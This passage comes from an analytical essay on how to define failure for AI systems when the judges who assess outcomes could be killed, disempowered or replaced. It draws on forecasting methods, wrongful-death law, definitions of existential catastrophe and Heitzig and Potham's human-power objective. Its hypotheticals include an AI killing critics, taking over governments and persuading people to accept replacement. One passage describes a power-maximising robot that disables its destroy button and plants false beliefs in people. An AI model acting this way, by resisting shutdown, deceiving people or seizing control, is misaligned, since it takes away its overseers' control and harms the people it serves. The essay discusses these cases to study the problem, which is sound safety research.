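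Extinction removes the first term, because nobody is left to record a score. The remaining term, (1 − q)p², is lowest when p = 0, so someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction gets the best possible score by forecasting zero. Counting disapprovals creates the same distortion, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the total. Even if humanity survives, a forecast for the year 2100 can't be scored soon enough to teach today's forecasters much.

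*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests rewarding people for predicting another group's judgement. If a forecaster predicts p and the other group's median forecast is m, the forecaster's score could be (p − m)², where lower is better. The organisers can calculate this within days. When the other group is skilled and studying the same evidence, the best way to predict its answer may be to work out the right answer.

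Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers later became known, and found that it worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly. They also used it to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could fully check those estimates, because people can observe the effects of only the policy that a government adopts. The first result is encouraging, but the forecasters had a lifetime of feedback on ordinary events, and no one has had any on human extinction.

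In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the method to catastrophic risks over the coming century. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, made forecasts alone and then in teams, and exchanged written arguments over several months. Participants stated their own beliefs and also predicted what each group would say, which the organisers could score without waiting until 2100. The two groups still disagreed considerably about extinction at the end. A participant could therefore predict the other group's answer well while thinking it wrong, so a good score would not show whose own belief was more accurate.

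Agreement between the two groups would not have shown that their forecasts were right either. Suppose the real risk is 10 per cent, but both groups say 1 per cent because they read too much into humanity's survival so far. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who spots the mistake and answers 10 per cent gets a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081, while one who repeats the mistake gets none. Adding a third group would help only if its members did not make the same mistake. A panel of Last Judges would have this problem too if they all relied on one AI system's prediction, since an error in it would mislead them all.

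## Should losing the judges count as failure in itself?

Judging in advance moves the verdict to a time when the judges still exist. Another repair is to keep the later-disapproval criterion and add that an outcome also fails if it kills people or destroys their power or their ability to revise their judgement, whatever anyone says about it later. Policy C then fails because it kills 100 judges, and nobody has to guess what they would have said. English law once had a similar gap, and how Parliament closed it helps show what this repair involves.

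### When it was cheaper to kill

In *Baker v Bolton and others*, an English case of 1808, a man and his wife fell from the roof of a coach, and she later died. He sued over the loss of her company and help. Lord Ellenborough allowed him damages for his own bruises, but limited damages for his distress and the loss of her company to the time before her death. In a civil court, he said, "the death of a human being could not be complained of as an injury". Under a separate common-law rule, the victim's own claim ended when the victim died.

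Suppose an injury costs a household £10 a month for twenty years. The person who caused it would owe £2,400 if the victim lived that long, but only £10 if the victim died after a month. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, repeats the saying that it was "far less expensive to kill than to maim". Policy C similarly looked attractive under a system that counts disapprovals, because people who have died can't disapprove.

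The UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* let families claim compensation when someone's wrongful act had killed a relative, which gave someone other than the victim standing to complain. The Act is often called Lord Campbell's Act, and Gray notes in the *Monash University Law Review* that Campbell had himself reported *Baker v Bolton*. An Act of 1934 also allowed a claim on behalf of the dead person's estate. In *Rose v Ford*, a House of Lords case, a woman of 23 died four days after a car collision, and her father sued both for himself and his wife as dependants and for his daughter's estate.

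The 1846 Act did not make death an injury in its own right. swarblaw, a collection of case summaries, quotes a judge who explained that Parliament wanted to stop the victim's death from freeing the wrongdoer from liability, so the family could sue only where the victim could have. In his case, the victim had already accepted compensation, so the family had no claim. Courts therefore had to ask what claim the dead person would have had, much as we would reach a hypothetical verdict by asking what a dead judge would have said. *Damages for Wrongful Death* adds that the Act inhibited the courts from developing a general right to damages for a death.

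Giving dependants legal standing would help when an AI system kills the 30 critics of policy A, because their relatives could object. It would not help after extinction, which leaves no dependants and nobody to administer an estate. Criminal law is a closer model, because murder is a crime for what the killer does to the victim, whether or not a relative complains. Under the second test, losing the judges likewise counts as failure in itself, even if nobody is left to object.

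### What is potential?

Researchers who study the worst possible outcomes already use definitions that don't mention approval. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the best-known ones. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both cover extinction and Ord's three kinds of dystopia, including the one that most of its inhabitants want.

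But each definition relies on a value judgement. Bostrom's contains the word "desirable", and Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Greaves tries three ways of defining "potential" precisely, using the example of a dictatorship with a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1 per cent chance of falling.

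Suppose that before the dictators took over, humanity had an equal chance of a future worth 100 and one worth 20. After the takeover, the future is worth 1 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if it falls.

Greaves rejects defining potential as the value of the best future still possible. Under that definition, potential is 100 both before and after the takeover, so nothing has been lost. She adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could put humanity back together.

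Potential could instead be the expected value of the future, which falls from 60 to about 2. This gives the answer most people would want. On the last reading, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because people won't follow that course. If everybody rose up together, the dictators might well lose, so on this reading their takeover could reduce potential very little.

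Greaves concludes that, properly understood, lost potential is the same thing as lost expected value. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C happens] > α(E[V] − E[V if humanity dies out now]),

where V is the value of a whole future and α is a large fraction below 1. With α = 0.8 and extinction worth 0, the takeover costs 58 of the 60 points and easily qualifies.

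Unlike the later-disapproval criterion, this definition can count an event as a catastrophe even if nobody is left to judge it. The dictatorship can qualify even if nobody has yet found out that it is permanent. But the formula contains V, a standard for ranking entire futures, so it again relies on the true objective. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* complained that defining catastrophe by lost expected value makes everything depend on the word "value", which is opaque.

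The formula also assumes that extinction would be very bad, as Greaves makes clear. Suppose someone expects the future to contain so much suffering that it is worth −10. Extinction would then be an improvement, so it would not qualify, but an event that changes nothing would, because a loss of 0 is greater than 0.8 × −10 = −8. People with this outlook would need a different benchmark.

One can reply that the definition doesn't require an exact V, because people who disagree about what makes a future good can still agree that some losses are enormous. Greaves observes that even people who deny that extinction would be very bad are likely to count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. This agreement helps with tyranny, but people still disagree about extinction, which is the case where the later-disapproval criterion failed.

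### Counting deaths and damage

Greaves discusses keeping disputes about value out of the definition by describing the bad events in neutral terms. Whoever writes the description still uses their own values to decide what to include, but people who don't share those values can apply it.

Legislators tend to work this way. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

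Policy C, with 100 deaths, is well over the limit of 50, but killing the 30 critics of policy A is under it. A system that spends forty years persuading 90 judges that humanity should make way for machines, and does nothing else, has killed nobody and damaged no property. Thresholds like these cover removal, once it is large enough, but not replacement or disempowerment that leaves everyone healthy. This would be a serious fault in a general definition of failure, but it is a minor one in a law that tells companies which risks to assess, since inspectors can count deaths more easily than they can measure lost influence.

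### When preferences stop making sense

Steiner rejects V, so he can't define catastrophe by lost value. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he instead counts it as bad behaviour in itself when an AI system pushes the world to a point where describing people as having preferences no longer works.

Suppose three sensible models of a town's residents score a new park at 6, 7 and 7, but score a plan to merge all the residents' minds into one at 90, −40 and 5. Steiner thinks the whole idea of human preference breaks down in strange states like the merger, where the models disagree widely. He denies that these states include a hidden paradise, which a believer in true values might hope the score of 90 reveals. He wants AI systems to avoid such states.

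A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI systems to invent new technologies. Steiner grants that avoiding unfamiliar states can hold back anyone with large ambitions. His rule therefore has to allow some novelty, and to distinguish a new kind of power station, about which people's preferences remain fairly clear, from the merging of minds.

Extinction fails Steiner's test because it leaves no people to describe. But many of the other outcomes that caused problems for the criterion would pass it. The 90 judges who welcome their replacement have clear preferences, and so do the frightened subjects of a police state. Steiner doesn't rely on this test alone; his list also includes interpreting people in ways they dislike.

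His reason for the rule is that we want AI systems to reason about us in some ways and not others, and he thinks this needs no deeper justification. That avoids V, but it has the same weakness as other standards tied to people alive today, because it makes them the judges of when preferences have broken down.

### Measuring what people could do

Power may be easier to define than value, because we can ask what people are able to bring about without asking whether it would be good. Heitzig and Potham (2025) build an objective for AI systems on this idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They count the goals a person could reach rather than trying to learn what the person wants, because they think people's goals change and nobody can reliably identify them.

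For each possible goal g, let p_g be the chance that the person would reach g if they tried, given their knowledge, their mistakes and what everyone else does. Let X be the sum of p_g² over all the goals. The person's power is log₂ X, in bits.

Heitzig and Potham square the chance of reaching each goal, so that reliable options count for more, and X is the sum of these squares. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit of power. If the person can only choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two further outcomes, there are four goals, each with a chance of 1/2. X is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits of power.

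They tested the objective on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from the square the human wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because this let the human reach more squares.

Heitzig and Potham combine many people's power by giving each person an entry of −1/X and adding up the entries. (A further exponent doesn't affect which of two totals is higher.) Reducing someone from two options to one lowers their entry from −1/2 to −1. If one other person also has two options, giving that person more can't make up for the loss, however many are added, because their entry will always rise by less than 1/2.

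Two other people's gains can outweigh that loss. If each goes from two options to five, their entries rise by 0.3 each, and 0.6 is more than 0.5. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove a general result for entries of the form −1/X^ξ. If k others start with the same power as one person, their gains cannot outweigh the loss of that person's last choice, provided that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To protect each of our 100 judges against the other 99, ξ must be at least about 6.65.

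The total also depends on who is on the list, which Heitzig and Potham take as given. Suppose each of the 100 judges has two options, and a dead judge either drops off the list or stays on it with 0 bits.

| Outcome | Dead dropped from the list | Dead kept at 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 alive | −50 | −50 |
| 30 killed | −35 | −65 |
| All killed | 0 | −100 |

Higher totals are better, so if the dead are removed from the list, extinction gets the best possible score, just as it did when the system counted disapprovals. The list must therefore stay fixed, but then it leaves out children born later. A list that grows to include them penalises births, since each new person with two options lowers the total by half a point. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population ethics and who counts as human.

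With a fixed list, the measure handles removal and disempowerment well. It handles replacement less well, because it counts the goals people could pursue, whatever they want. If a system converts 90 judges to its cause and leaves them free to do anything they could do before, their measured power is unchanged. To protect people's ability to revise their judgement, the second test would also have to check whether the converts could still change their minds.

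### Measuring what can be undone

Heitzig and Potham describe their measure as partly a form of reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018 to measure an AI system's side effects. The basic idea is to compare the states still reachable after an action with those that would have been reachable if the system had done nothing. Suppose a town has ten possible layouts, all reachable today. If demolishing an old street rules out the six that include it, the loss is 6/10. Repainting the street rules out none, because somebody can paint it again.

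This gives extinction a very large loss without any vote, since every state with those people in it becomes unreachable. But Heitzig and Potham point out that earlier measures of this kind are defined from the AI system's perspective. If a system seized control of every government and could hand it back at any time, the system could still reach all the old states, but the people it had overthrown could reach none of them. The second test depends on whether people could undo the change.

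A system can preserve people's ability to reconsider simply by asking them to confirm an order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the value of reaching a goal shrinks by 1 per cent with each step of delay. The person's score for reaching the intended goal is 0.891 if the system obeys at once and about 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once. A second request lowers it to 0.958, because of the delay and the chance of a mistaken answer.

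### Changes that people want

The second test doesn't depend on what anyone says afterwards, so it can count things that people freely choose as failures. Suppose a woman with eight options wants to take a permanent religious vow that will leave her with one. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, the vow changes her entry in the total from −1/8 to −1 for the rest of her life, so a system that maximised the total would have a reason to discourage her.

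Heitzig and Potham would answer that taking the vow is one of her goals, so a system that always refused to help would also reduce her power. They expect their system to obey after checking that she means it. But their worked example assumes a system that gives no weight to anyone's later power. A system that did would have to balance her freedom to bind herself now against the options she would lose over the next fifty years. They say such a system would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person very unlikely to use them.

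Whole populations may also want to change. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* describes a "Problem of Good Extinction". If existential risk means the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, then people who gradually and willingly turned themselves into a better species would be causing a catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by referring to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Similarly, *are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord's definition also covers the potential of humanity's descendants.

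The wider definition, which is based on potential, can permit replacing the judges, whom the second test was meant to protect. If a system kills our 100 judges and raises 100 contented, intelligent successors, intelligent life continues and its potential may be intact. Greaves even allows that a takeover by AI systems without consciousness need not be an existential catastrophe if those systems create large numbers of beings with good lives.

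One could exempt any loss that the people concerned have freely accepted. That would allow the vow and the slow change of species but still condemn the killing. But a system could try to persuade people to accept a loss, so someone would have to decide which kinds of persuasion leave a choice free, which is no easier here than it was for later approval. A more modest answer is to apply the second test only to permanent losses that affect almost everyone. The woman could then take her vow, since plenty of judges would remain, but an irreversible change would still fail the test even if a whole population wanted it. Without a limit of this kind, the test could forbid an AI system from doing almost anything, like the rule that gives every reachable version of a person a veto.

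### Power as a proxy

Any formula for power is a measurable stand-in for something people care about, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The list of goals is an obvious weak point. If the list distinguishes 64 flavours of ice cream but only two election results, a person who can choose between two flavours and cast the deciding vote has 2 bits of power. Taking away the vote and offering all 64 flavours raises this to 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen set of goals, or a model of the world with the wrong level of detail, could produce convenient errors like this.

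They also predict uncomfortable behaviour even when the formula works as intended. If the robot has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this made them cooperate better. It might also do research whose results only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping.

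Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. But "total human power" here means the number the formula produces, which may leave something out. A robot that nobody can permanently switch off has taken away an option that many people would rank above thousands of others.

Their better reply is that the system should not maximise the number. They expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, and maximising it might drive those aspects to a very bad level. So they have the robot favour actions with higher scores without always taking the highest. They also mention using power as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never fall below its starting level, although this might leave no permissible action. A constraint fits the second test better, since that test is only about whether an outcome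 has destroyed people's power. The system would then have no reason to keep adding flavours, but it could still offset a lost vote by adding a few.

### Judges who survive but judge badly

People often argue for keeping humanity going because it preserves options. If we are unsure whether the future will be good, we can survive now, learn more and decide later, whereas extinction can't be reversed. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that people in the worst futures will probably be unable or unwilling to use the option. If they were wise, well-meaning and in control, their world would probably not be so terrible.

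Suppose the future has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20, for an average of −2. If people in the bad future could always end it, at a value of 0, the average would rise to +6, so the option to end it would be worth 8 points. If they could end it only one time in ten, the average would be −1.2, and the option would be worth 0.8 points.

The post collects similar arguments from several writers. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of the bad in the future to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Lukas Gloor notes that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, they will already have avoided most bad futures, so the option to stop is available mainly to people who don't need it.

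One commenter thought that even a future under reflective human control could be dreadful, because many people have dreadful values. They might demand harsh retribution, punish outsiders or accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter compared this to paperclip-making machines that reflect for a long time on whether to make the paperclips green or blue. Another commenter pointed out that if people keep all their options open, losing control remains one of them.

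Gloor accepts, though, that option value has some weight, since later people will know more and might discover considerations that change how we see the risks. Another commenter complained that the post's title makes it sound like an attack on keeping options open in general, when it concerns only one argument for preventing extinction. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and it doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

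Nearly all of this is compatible with the second test. Under that test, destroying the judges is a failure, but their survival doesn't make an outcome a success. Having bad judges is a reason to keep other standards as well, but it doesn't justify removing the judges.

The dispute is harder to set aside when every available outcome fails. Suppose an AI system must choose between painless extinction and a permanent tyranny in which everyone suffers and disapproves. Extinction fails only the second test and the tyranny fails both, but counting failed tests doesn't show which is worse. Someone who prioritizes preventing suffering may prefer extinction, while someone who thinks the tyranny has even a small chance of falling may prefer survival. A definition of failure can leave the two outcomes unranked, but a system that has to choose between them needs some standard of value.
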